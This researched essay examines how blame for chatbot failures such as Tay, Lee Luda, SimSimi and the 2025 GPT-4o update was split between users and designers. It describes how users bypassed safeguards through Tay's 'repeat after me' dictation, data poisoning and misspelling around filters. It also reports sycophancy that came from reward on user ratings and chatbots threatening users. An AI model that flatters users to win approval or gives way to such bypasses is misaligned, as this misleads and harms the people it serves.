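# How blame for early chatbot failures was divided between users and designers

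## The chatbots that failed in public and the parties who could be blamed

Early chatbots, computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, followed scripts. Eliza, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned them back into questions. By the 2010s, companies could train chatbots on large collections of human conversation and release them to anyone with a phone. Some of these chatbots insulted people, repeated racist slogans or threatened the person they were talking to, and in the 2020s families began to sue chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives. Each failure set off an argument about who had caused it and who should answer for it.

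Nearly all of these arguments involve two parties, the users and the designer. The users are the people who converse with a chatbot, whether in good faith or to provoke it. The designer is the company, together with its staff, that builds the chatbot and decides how and where to release it. People also blame the training data, the text from which a chatbot's model (the program that produces its replies) learned before release. Since data cannot be at fault, that blame can pass to the people who wrote the text and to those who chose to use it.

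### Tay

The most studied failure is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes its persona as an American woman of 18 to 24 who used slang and emojis, told jokes, read horoscopes and commented on people's selfies. Microsoft wanted an audience of young adults. Tay's Twitter profile described an AI with "zero chill" that got smarter as people talked to it (AFP, *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot*, 2016). The launch pitch also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016).

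Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay, which shared the technology of its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. By 2016, XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had taken part in more than 10 billion conversations. Neff and Nagy report that people were generally satisfied with it.

Within hours, Tay had denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and abused women, among them the game developer Zoë Quinn, whom online harassers had already targeted for years. Some users had set out to provoke such posts, though how much of the output they caused is a more complicated technical question. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. Its last post read "C U soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today". Microsoft deleted the offensive posts, but people had already taken screenshots of many of them.

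Counts of Tay's tweets differ slightly. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) put the total at more than 96,000 on 24 March, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) put it at more than 95,000. Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 on the account at the end of April. Microsoft's deletions may explain part of the gap.

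Microsoft apologised on 25 March. Five days later Tay briefly came back. It posted a joke about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported that the loop filled the Twitter feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and said, in a statement printed in The Independent's *TayTweets*, that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. It never released Tay to the public again. The second failure gets much less attention than the first, perhaps because no trolls were involved and so there was no dispute over who was to blame.

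### Later cases

Journalists and scholars have compared most later failures with Tay. The cases below matter most to the argument over blame. The date given for each of the two deaths is that of the lawsuit.

| Date | Chatbot and designer | What happened | Where people laid the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to 2019 | Zo, Microsoft | Tay's successor avoided politics and religion by design, yet in 2017 it told a reporter that the Quran was violent | Training data; the designer's filters |
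| December 2020 to January 2021 | Lee Luda, Scatter Lab (South Korea) | Made hateful remarks about minorities; its designer had trained it on people's private messages | Users who baited it; training data; the designer |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3, Meta | Repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories within days of release | Training data and web searches; users; the designer |
| February 2023 | Bing's chatbot, Microsoft | Insulted and threatened users and professed love to a journalist | Users who pressed it in long conversations; the designer |
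| October 2024 | Character.AI, from the company of that name | A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with a chatbot character | The company, its founders and Google, all of whom she sued |
| May and July 2025 | Grok, xAI | Brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies, and two months later praised Hitler | Staff who had changed its instructions; users who provoked it |
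| August 2025 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Parents sued after their 16-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation | The designer, according to the parents; misuse, according to OpenAI |

The user's role changes through the table. The people who provoked Tay were strangers having fun at other people's expense. In the Character.AI and ChatGPT lawsuits, the user is the person who died. The explanation that bad people had corrupted a harmless product worked tolerably well for Tay, but it is hard to apply to these suits. Bing's chatbot falls somewhere in between, because some of its users were probing for weaknesses but few of them were asking for threats.

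### Four routes to an objectionable sentence

Suppose a railway company's chatbot for passengers produces the sentence "People from Eastbridge are thieves." That sentence could have come about in four ways.

When a chatbot says something offensive, the obvious person to blame is the user, who may have asked for it. Chatbots build each reply from what the user has just typed, so a user who types "repeat after me", or asks for a speech by a bigoted station master, can often get the sentence they want.

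The sentence may have come in through online learning, in which the designer lets a chatbot keep changing after release based on what users say to it. Over the weekend, a few dozen pranksters tell the chatbot about the thieves of Eastbridge. The system stores their remarks as examples of how people talk, and on Monday it repeats one to a passenger who only wants to find a lost suitcase. Security researchers call this data poisoning when it is deliberate. The passenger is innocent, and the blame belongs to the pranksters and to whoever allowed a public service to learn from strangers without checking what they taught it. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student post, describes the commercial appeal for Microsoft, which was in effect getting its training data from the crowd and saving the cost of preparing it by hand.

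Alternatively, the model may have learned the sentence before the chatbot opened. In that case, the company bought a model whose makers had trained it on an old local forum, where people from the next town had complained about Eastbridge for years. The model learned to associate the town with those complaints in the same way it learned grammar. Something similar happened to IBM's question-answering system Watson, which began to swear after its developers gave it Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang. Suspicion falls on the people who chose the text and did not clean it. The forum's members also contributed, though they did not know that a railway's chatbot would one day use their words.

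Finally, the designer may have more or less asked for the sentence. Designers give chatbots standing instructions that users do not see, set filters, and decide what tone to reward. If a marketing manager wrote "be cheeky, and take sides in local rivalries", the sentence is close to what the manager asked for. Designers can also make a chatbot too cautious. According to IEEE Spectrum, Microsoft built Zo to shut down talk of politics and religion and, if a user persisted, to leave with the line "im better than u bye".

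An investigator with access to the system can often tell these routes apart. If the sentence disappears when a new passenger starts a fresh conversation, the first passenger's instruction probably produced it. A copy of the chatbot saved before release can help distinguish the forum from the pranksters, because it would produce the sentence only if the forum was the source. Deleting the manager's instruction tests whether that instruction was responsible. Outsiders rarely have this access and rely on screenshots, which often leave out the earlier part of the conversation, so they tend to argue about how the sentence arose and who is to blame at the same time.

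Real cases also mix these routes, and the designer has some part in all of them. Somebody at the railway decided that the chatbot would obey requests to repeat things, and somebody switched the learning on. So even when a user did make a chatbot say something, the designer can still have something to explain, though having a part in it does not always make the company guilty.

### What "blame" can mean

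Much of the quarrelling comes from the word itself, which people use for several different things.

Causal contribution is the least demanding of them. A party contributes causally if something it did helped bring about the outcome, whether or not it was at fault. The members of the old forum contributed in this sense to the railway's embarrassment, and so did the engineer who kept the servers running that Monday.

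Moral responsibility requires more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; been able to know what might follow; and been free to act otherwise. The weekend pranksters meet all three. A junior engineer who loaded the forum text on a manager's orders, without having seen it, may fail the second and perhaps part of the third. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter definition of blame, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg: a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty.

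Accountability is a duty to explain and justify what happened and to put it right. Cooper and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty, which might be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the people harmed. The accountable actor need not be at fault, and may be the person at the top of the hierarchy, the only one able to explain the system, or the one with the money. The head of the railway, for example, owes the people of Eastbridge an explanation even if she had never heard of the chatbot before Monday.

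Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warned against treating it as a substitute for accountability. Accountability extends to everyone who contributed to the outcome, but once a court has found someone to pay, the others can consider themselves free of blame.

Distinctions of this sort are older than chatbots. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry started from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished between causal responsibility, liability, the duties that go with a role, and the mental capacity to be responsible.

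Holding the trolls more morally responsible does not have to make the designer less so, although talk of "dividing" blame also suggests a fixed total. If the pranksters acted out of malice and the railway ignored an obvious danger, both can be seriously to blame, and catching another prankster does not improve the railway's conduct. Damages do have a roughly fixed total, since the payments should add up to the loss.

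Responsibility can also mean a duty to act, rather than blame for something already done. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, complained that his profession thought almost entirely about blame. He gave the example of a programmer who wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The code did what he had been asked to make it do, but nobody had asked him what would happen if a patient was underneath, and the device crushed someone when a technician lowered it to table height. Gotterbarn thought the programmer had a duty to consider that patient beforehand, whether or not anyone would later hold him to account. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call this kind of duty active responsibility and treat it separately from culpability, since a designer can have it without having done anything wrong. Harvard's student post recommends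 precautions for a chatbot like Tay, such as checking by hand the conversations it learns from or limiting its learning to private messages. These precautions would make sense even if the trolls were entirely to blame.

### Same facts, different verdicts

So two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about blame. Sometimes they are answering different questions, one asking who acted badly and the other who should pay. But they can disagree even when they are answering the same question, and the comparison between Tay and XiaoIce shows how.

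Neff and Nagy point out that functionally similar code behaved acceptably on Chinese social networks and disastrously on Twitter. One interpretation is that the users made the difference, since they were what changed. Another is that Microsoft was responsible, because it chose an open platform with a known culture of harassment and pranks. The two interpretations share the same facts but differ on what to treat as normal. Someone who sees trolls as a permanent condition that any competent builder allows for will blame the builder, while someone who thinks people ought to use a product as its maker intended will blame the trolls. Microsoft's talk of a "coordinated attack" fits the second view. The design researcher Caroline Sinders took the first, calling a bot that people can teach to be racist a "design flaw". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* took a position between them, arguing that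 Tay reflected its users but that its design shaped how it did so.

They may also disagree about what a designer should have foreseen. Misuse is use for a purpose the designer forbids or did not intend. It is foreseeable if a designer could reasonably have expected it and planned for it, but there is much room to disagree about what is reasonable. In research that Neff and Nagy cite, De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry had found by 2001 that people bullied and insulted chatbots, which counts against any claim that abuse was a surprise in 2016. It is harder to say whether Microsoft should have expected the particular form the abuse took.

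The standard for negligence also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, code that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he had expected. Computer worms were new then, so it was an open question whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse today. By the same reasoning, a company that released an unguarded learning chatbot in 2023 would have had a weaker defence than Microsoft had in 2016, because it would have known about Tay.

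## What the technical record shows about the causes

How careless Microsoft was in 2016 depends partly on what went wrong inside Tay, which the company has barely explained. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised for a "critical oversight" but did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked (The Washington Post, *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac*, 2016). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who read Tay's tweets before Microsoft deleted them. Their findings are enough to test the claim that malicious users caused the failure, but not to settle it fully.

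### What users dictated to Tay

The best-known trick needed no technical skill. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would try, the user typed a sentence, and Tay posted it. Davi Ottenheimer explained the sequence in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) and noted that people then took a screenshot of only the last step, so the sentence looked like Tay's own opinion.

The "repeat after me" function also bypassed whatever defences Tay had. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark and failed, because Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then switched to "repeat after me". This is the first route in the railway example, the user's own instruction, and Tay did not need to learn anything to produce the sentence.

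How much of the offensive output was dictated is harder to establish. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation", but he published only a small sample, which he called non-random. He also cited The Verge as having reached the same conclusion, but its article *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) said only that "many" of the nastiest tweets were copies, and listed some that nobody had dictated. Dictation therefore probably explains most of the slogans that made Tay notorious, but not all of the offensive output.

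There is also some doubt about why Tay had the "repeat after me" function. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, thought that developers had added it for their own use and that testers had failed to remove it. A reader's tip led him to ALICE, an open-source chatbot with a library of hand-written rules, some of which make it repeat things. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), a post on his blog Exploring Possibility Space, he inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something like it. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because when he tried the standard version of ALICE, it answered "repeat after me" with three dots, although it did obey "repeat this".

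BuzzFeed News, however, described the function as one of Tay's games, and Fortune noted that chatbots had repeated users' statements to keep them talking since SmarterChild in the late 1990s. If Thomas was right, Microsoft's testers missed a leftover function, but deliberately including it as a game would arguably be a worse mistake.

### What Tay composed itself

Users did not dictate all of Tay's replies. During an unremarkable conversation, one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The Verge found other undictated replies, including two about Caitlyn Jenner, the former athlete who had come out as a transgender woman. One called her a hero and the other denied that she was a real woman. Within 15 hours Tay had also called feminism a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism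 now".

Thomas thought the Gervais reply was typical of software that joins associated words in a grammatical pattern without understanding how they are related. If so, no troll wrote the sentence, and perhaps no other person did. He suggested that readers would hardly notice the mistake if the software had put Jesus and Christianity into the same pattern.

Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, argued that Tay was toxic before its public release. One of its wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity expected that most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of old text. If so, the trolls of 23 March cannot have taught them to Tay. One published example is weak evidence, but the idea fits Neff and Nagy's report that Tay and XiaoIce could both store conversations, search them and rank possible answers, since such a system copies by design.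 Microsoft's website described Tay's training data as public data that the company had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". Microsoft never released the data, so outsiders cannot check how well it did this.

The popular explanation was online learning. Jezebel's *How Microsoft's teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* described Tay as adding whatever people told it to its store of text, and BuzzFeed News gave a similar account. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* also claims that Tay began raising the trolls' themes with people who had not mentioned them, but it gives no example. Thomas believed something similar at first, but he searched for a case of dictated text reappearing later, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning.

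Microsoft had advertised Tay as a chatbot that got smarter with conversation, and said in its first statement about the failure, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a Wired article archived by the AI Incident Database, an outside expert named Mortensen suggested that Microsoft also had a practical motive for this design, because a chatbot with a fixed store of text could not discuss the day's weather or news.

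Online learning can ruin a chatbot. Thomas quoted a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on, and who traced the problem through his logs to one vitriolic person. Comparable logs would show whether Tay was corrupted in the same way, but Microsoft has not published any. Tay became a textbook case of data poisoning, though nobody outside Microsoft has shown that poisoning produced its worst tweets.

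### How organised the trolls were

Microsoft called the Tay episode a "coordinated attack". Much of the activity came from /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people they consider respectable. According to Know Your Meme, someone told /pol/ about Tay at around 2 pm Eastern time, and the thread received 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots. Thomas put the first thread at 11:00, which is the same time if he was using Pacific time.

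By his account, the board baited Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours without knowing how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. If those times are also Pacific, the trolls knew about "repeat after me" for only about four hours before Tay signed off, just after midnight Eastern time.

People coordinated loosely, sharing a technique and egging each other on in public, but nothing in these accounts suggests a plan made before the launch. BuzzFeed News reported that factions on 8chan, a board similar to 4chan, joined in, but didn't say how many people were involved. The 315 replies on 4chan may also have come from far fewer than 315 people. The number of people hardly matters for the dictated tweets, because one person who knew the phrase could produce as many as they liked.

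Microsoft's staff seem to have acted that day. Tay at first told a user that it supported Gamergate, a campaign of harassment against women in the video game industry, but later sent near-identical replies that began "Gamer Gate sux". The Washington Post took the change as a sign that the team had intervened. Thomas attributed the same reply to a built-in rule against trolling, and New America reports that Tay did have prepared answers on some subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold. If the Post was right, people at Microsoft knew about the trolling while Tay was still posting. They could not have read everything, since 96,000 tweets in 16 hours is about 100 a minute.

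### Why XiaoIce did better

XiaoIce had run in China since 2014 without a scandal like Tay's, and Twitter's users probably explain part of the contrast. But the two chatbots also differed in language, platform and moderation, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the users from the effects of these other differences.

Much of XiaoIce's conversation took place in messaging apps such as WeChat and QQ, where a prankster has a smaller audience. Chinese censorship may also have protected it. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes the argument that people are careful what they say when they could lose their accounts, and that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the platform would delete the messages. XiaoIce also had its own filters. Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, reported that Microsoft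 would not clarify whether they covered politics, although journalists had found that the chatbot evaded questions about Tiananmen.

Censorship cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft had released a similar chatbot in Japan and, as BuzzFeed News noted, had seen no failure like Tay's there either.

The designers' own account suggests that XiaoIce also differed from Tay in how it screened what it learned from users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, report that XiaoIce drew 70% of its replies from its own past conversations, the practice that supposedly ruined Tay. However, the designers removed exchanges with inappropriate content, and the system checked that a reply fitted XiaoIce's persona before reusing it. If that worked as they describe, a chatbot can learn from users without ending badly, and the result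 depends a good deal on what the designer lets through. But Zhou and colleagues were describing their own product two years after Tay, and some of this care may have been a response to it.

Liu reported in *'My China Dream is moving to the United States'* that the Chinese company Tencent eventually withdrew the QQ version of XiaoIce. The chatbot had given the answer quoted in the title when asked about the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Few people in America would have called this a scandal. Nobody tried releasing Tay on Twitter with XiaoIce's filters, which would have been the clearest test of the setting's effect.

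### Taking the causes away one at a time

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. The table below applies this test to Tay, removing one condition at a time. The answers are conjectures, since nobody can repeat the events under different conditions.

| Take away | What would probably have gone | What would probably have remained |
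|---|---|---|
| The trolls | The dictated slogans and the crowd that publicised them | The replies about Gervais and Jenner, which nobody dictated; a repeat function for the next prankster to find |
| The repeat function | The dictated tweets, including many of the most notorious | The composed replies; captions on pictures of Hitler; gradual poisoning, if Tay learned online |
| Twitter | The public audience, and abuse of named people in front of it | Similar replies on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and screenshots of them |
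| The weak filter, replaced by one that also checked dictated text and captions | Slurs and anything that mentioned Hitler, including the Gervais reply | Insults in ordinary words, such as the one about Jenner |

Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a caption over it. Smerity noted that Tay had only a small number of these captions, which made the feature easy to exploit, and users sent it pictures of Hitler's face.

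None of the four removals would have made the chatbot harmless, but some would have helped more than others. Taking Tay off Twitter would have helped less than some critics supposed, because the 4chan thread already included screenshots from Kik and GroupMe. A better filter would probably have helped most. Smerity reckoned that even a filter for swearing would have flagged most of the worst cases, though Tay would still have said something insulting. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay did have some filters for vulgarity, so the problem may have been mainly that they did not cover text dictated by users.

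Under the "but for" test, all four conditions caused at least part of what happened, but the test cannot rank them by fault. It shows that the trolls were necessary but not sufficient for the scandal as it unfolded. Microsoft could have changed the other three conditions.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

The explanation to test for Lee Luda is that its training data caused its failures. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old university student. It attracted around 750,000 users in about three weeks. Some of them soon traded tips on a message board for drawing it into sexual conversations without using words Scatter Lab had blocked, and boasted of turning it into a "sex slave". Kim Jong-yoon, the company's chief executive, said he had expected such abuse and that blocking keywords could not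 prevent all of it.

Up to this point the story resembles Tay's, but Luda also made hateful remarks that are hard to trace to the users who abused it. When asked about lesbians, it replied that it hated them and found them disgusting, and it made contemptuous remarks about Black people and disabled people. Kim had explained that Luda did not learn from its conversations as they happened. Scatter Lab planned to use them in later training, after its staff had marked which replies were acceptable. If that is right, the people who harassed Luda could not have taught it to make hateful remarks, although a leading question could still prompt one.

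Scatter Lab developed its chatbot Luda from private conversations. The company also ran an app called Science of Love, to which people uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to learn how their partners felt about them. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people to develop Luda, without removing or encrypting details such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Luda picked its replies from a database of roughly 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written. When it insulted a minority, it was probably repeating something someone had typed to a partner or friend.

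The "but for" test gives a different answer for Luda than for Tay. Luda would probably have made the remarks about minorities even without the abusive users, but not without the KakaoTalk messages, which also supplied most of its conversation. The training data therefore explains Luda's failure much better than Tay's, but this does not take the blame away from the designer. The women who wrote the messages did not know that a chatbot would reuse them. Scatter Lab chose the source, and it could have screened 100 million candidate replies for contempt as well as for sexual content.

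The company apologised in January 2021, said that the discriminatory remarks did not reflect its own views, and suspended the service. It also compared Luda to a child who was only beginning to talk with people, although the system was repeating adults. It defended its use of the messages by arguing that users of Science of Love had agreed to a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services. The commission rejected this argument in April 2021, finding that people could not have expected such a use from that wording, and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or a little over $90,000.

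Those penalties were for breaches of privacy. The commission did not rule on who was responsible for the hateful remarks, so its decision is good evidence of how Scatter Lab obtained its data but only indirect evidence of what caused the remarks. The company has not published the source of any particular remark. There is a decent reason for secrecy in this case, because publication would again expose the people who wrote the messages.

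### ChatGPT and the approval of ordinary users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The blogger lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quoted OpenAI's admission that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". This happened without anyone attacking ChatGPT or private messages leaking into its replies. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

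The cause lay in how OpenAI had trained the model. In this kind of training, a reward signal scores the model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI explained that the April update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as another reward signal, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

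People tend to like agreement, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree with them. Each user who pressed the thumbs-up was giving an honest opinion of one reply, not asking for a chatbot that encouraged other people's rash decisions. As in data poisoning, users' behaviour changed the system for everybody, but they acted without malice, and OpenAI decided how much their ratings should count. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

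Users' approval again played a role when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The company runs "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and look for problems that automatic tests might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of the testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results were good, so the company went ahead with the release.

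OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was testing the update with the same kind of approval it had used in training. A model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. I expect this fault to be harder to detect from ratings than almost any other.

The users' ratings probably made this update more flattering, but only because OpenAI chose to train on them. Both the ratings and that decision therefore pass the "but for" test, although only OpenAI was in a position to see how they would work together. Its explanation is more detailed than anything Microsoft published about Tay, and more believable because it reflects badly on the company. Still, it is OpenAI's own "early assessment", in which the company wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". OpenAI did not publish the weight it had given to the ratings or a test of each change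 on its own, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than the rest of the update.

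## How companies explained the failures

OpenAI's account of the update that made its chatbot flatter users was unusually detailed. After most failures, the company responsible puts out a few sentences through its press office within a day or two, before anyone can have fully worked out the causes. Such statements are poor evidence of what happened, because companies write them to protect themselves, but they show what a company wanted people to believe. Ananny and Hudson (2025) argue that people's explanations of why a system failed reveal how they think about systems. For example, a company that complains of "misuse" has some idea of proper use, which it may not have told the public about before.

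Embarrassing admissions like OpenAI's are worth more than most company statements. If a company changes its explanation from one day to the next, it presumably has a reason. It also matters whether the company blames its users, the training data, a supplier whose model it adopted, the machine, or itself.

### SimSimi and the people who taught it

Companies were blaming users for chatbots' language well before Tay. SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot, dates from 2002. Han, in *[Interview] Choi Jeonghoe, CEO of Simsimi, "ChatGPT Emergence Will Deepen Winner-Takes-All"*, reports that Choi was selling bedding online and built it as a marketing robot, which later became his business. It started with about 500 words, and as more people talked to it, Choi let them teach it replies.

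Users teach SimSimi by filling in a form with a sentence and an answer to it, and SimSimi may later give that answer to somebody else, according to The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016). So if SimSimi insults someone, a person wrote the insult, whereas the origin of Tay's insults is uncertain.

In early 2012 SimSimi became popular in Thailand, where it swore and made offensive remarks about politicians. The technology minister, Anudith Nakornthap, threatened to prosecute people who posted libelous remarks online, even when the program had generated them (The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*). Users would then be liable for sharing a remark even if they had not written it and had no say in how SimSimi worked. PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them. The blogger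 Saksith Saiyasombut thought the ministers had found "an easy scapegoat" for social problems that were much harder to fix (Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms*, 2012).

In Ireland in 2017, schoolchildren typed their own names into SimSimi and got back abuse that other users had attached to those names. The company suspended the service there, and people who opened the app saw the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while." The company did not respond to questions from the press (The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*), so this message, written in the voice of the app's yellow mascot, was the only explanation at the time. The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* quotes Liam Hackett, an anti-bullying campaigner, who said the company had a "duty of care" to suspend the app for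 all young people.

On its app store page, the company's standing reply to users who report bad language is that "Someone must have taught SimSimi to say inappropriate words." The company offers to act against the account responsible, but says that perfect safety "cannot be guaranteed" despite its heavy investment. On the same page, it also advertises the teaching as the app's main attraction, since anyone who chats with SimSimi is chatting with "tens of millions of minds". Choi told Han much the same thing and gave the example of a consoling reply that one stranger had written for another.

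This is true as an account of what caused SimSimi's behaviour, and it is consistent, because it credits users with the chatbot's kindness as well as blaming them for its cruelty. It works less well as a defence. The company built a system that delivered users' remarks without revealing who wrote them, which made it well suited to school bullying. Choi said the firm's "ethical issues" abroad dated from 2016 and that it had spent about three years developing technology to deal with them, but he had already seen the problem in the Thai dispute of 2012. Filtering is difficult, though. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, which Song, Hong and colleagues wrote with a co-author from SimSimi, draws on more than six million logged exchanges and notes that users deliberately misspell words to get past filters.

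### Coca-Cola and Gawker

Coca-Cola's failure in February 2015 involved a program that did not learn. In a campaign launched during the Super Bowl, the company invited people to reply to unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. The program then arranged the words of each unpleasant tweet into a picture, such as a mouse or a palm tree in sunglasses, and Coca-Cola's account posted it.

Staff at the news site Gawker noticed that Coca-Cola's program had arranged the words of a white nationalist slogan into the shape of a dog. Adam Pash, who ran Gawker's editorial labs, then wrote a bot that tweeted *Mein Kampf* line by line and tagged each line for Coca-Cola. For a couple of hours, Coca-Cola published lines from the book in the shape of cats and bananas, as The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) describes. The company suspended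 the campaign the next day.

Feldman's *Coke Ends #MakeItHappy Campaign After Gawker's Hitler Trolling* quotes the company's statement. Coca-Cola called it "unfortunate" that Gawker was trying to turn the campaign "into something that it isn't", and described Pash's bot as a perfect example of the negativity it had wanted to address. The company did not apologise or mention its own program. ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content* noted the omission and pointed out that the tweet generator was Coca-Cola's.

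Gawker did provoke the failure deliberately, and said so. But Coca-Cola had built the campaign on the premise that people post hateful things on Twitter, so it had little reason to be surprised when they did. Coca-Cola could also have apologised, as the New England Patriots, an American football team, had done three months earlier after someone tricked their automated account into tweeting a racial slur.

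### Microsoft's three explanations of Tay

Microsoft explained Tay's behaviour three times in two days. The earliest explanation is probably the one in Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), which Fortune published on the morning of 24 March. Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project, designed for human engagement" and attributed the offensive replies to its learning. *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (Snopes, 2016) gives a longer wording, which adds that the replies were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". This version mentions users only as people who interacted with Tay.

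Later that Thursday, if the statements are in the right order, Microsoft began to blame users. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* quotes the new statement in full. Microsoft kept the opening sentence from the earlier statement but dropped the one about learning. It now called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical", and said it had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

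The second statement describes users acting and Microsoft finding out and reacting. The word "skills" makes a function that Microsoft had built sound like a talent of the young woman Tay was designed to imitate. If "commenting skills" referred to the "repeat after me" function, this statement fits the technical record better than the first, since dictation requires no learning. It would also mean that Microsoft already knew how the worst tweets had come about, but described it in words only an insider could understand. But the phrase might equally have meant Tay's ability to reply to people at all. The game developer Zoë Quinn had not volunteered for the experiment.

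Peter Lee's blog post, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), followed on Friday 25 March (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). It was much longer than the earlier statements and, unlike them, was an apology. Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Three sentences later he wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

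Lee held the attackers responsible for the attack and Microsoft responsible for failing to foresee it, so he could accept full responsibility for Microsoft's failure while still blaming the attackers. He nonetheless conceded a good deal, because failing to foresee a danger that one ought to have foreseen is roughly what people mean by negligence. A more defensive company would have blamed only the attackers.

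Lee accepted "full" responsibility for a lapse of foresight but not for the design, writing that the tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay". That is hard to accept if Microsoft deliberately included the repeat function as a game, because then Tay was working as intended whenever it posted a slogan that a user had dictated.

Much of the post describes Microsoft's precautions. The company had done "a lot of filtering" and "extensive user studies", and had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Lee may have chosen his words loosely, but testing whether people enjoy a chatbot is different from testing what they can make it do to others. He also cited XiaoIce, which he said 40 million people were using, and presented Tay as an attempt to find out whether a similar system would work in "a radically different cultural environment". A reader could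 easily conclude that the American environment was at fault.

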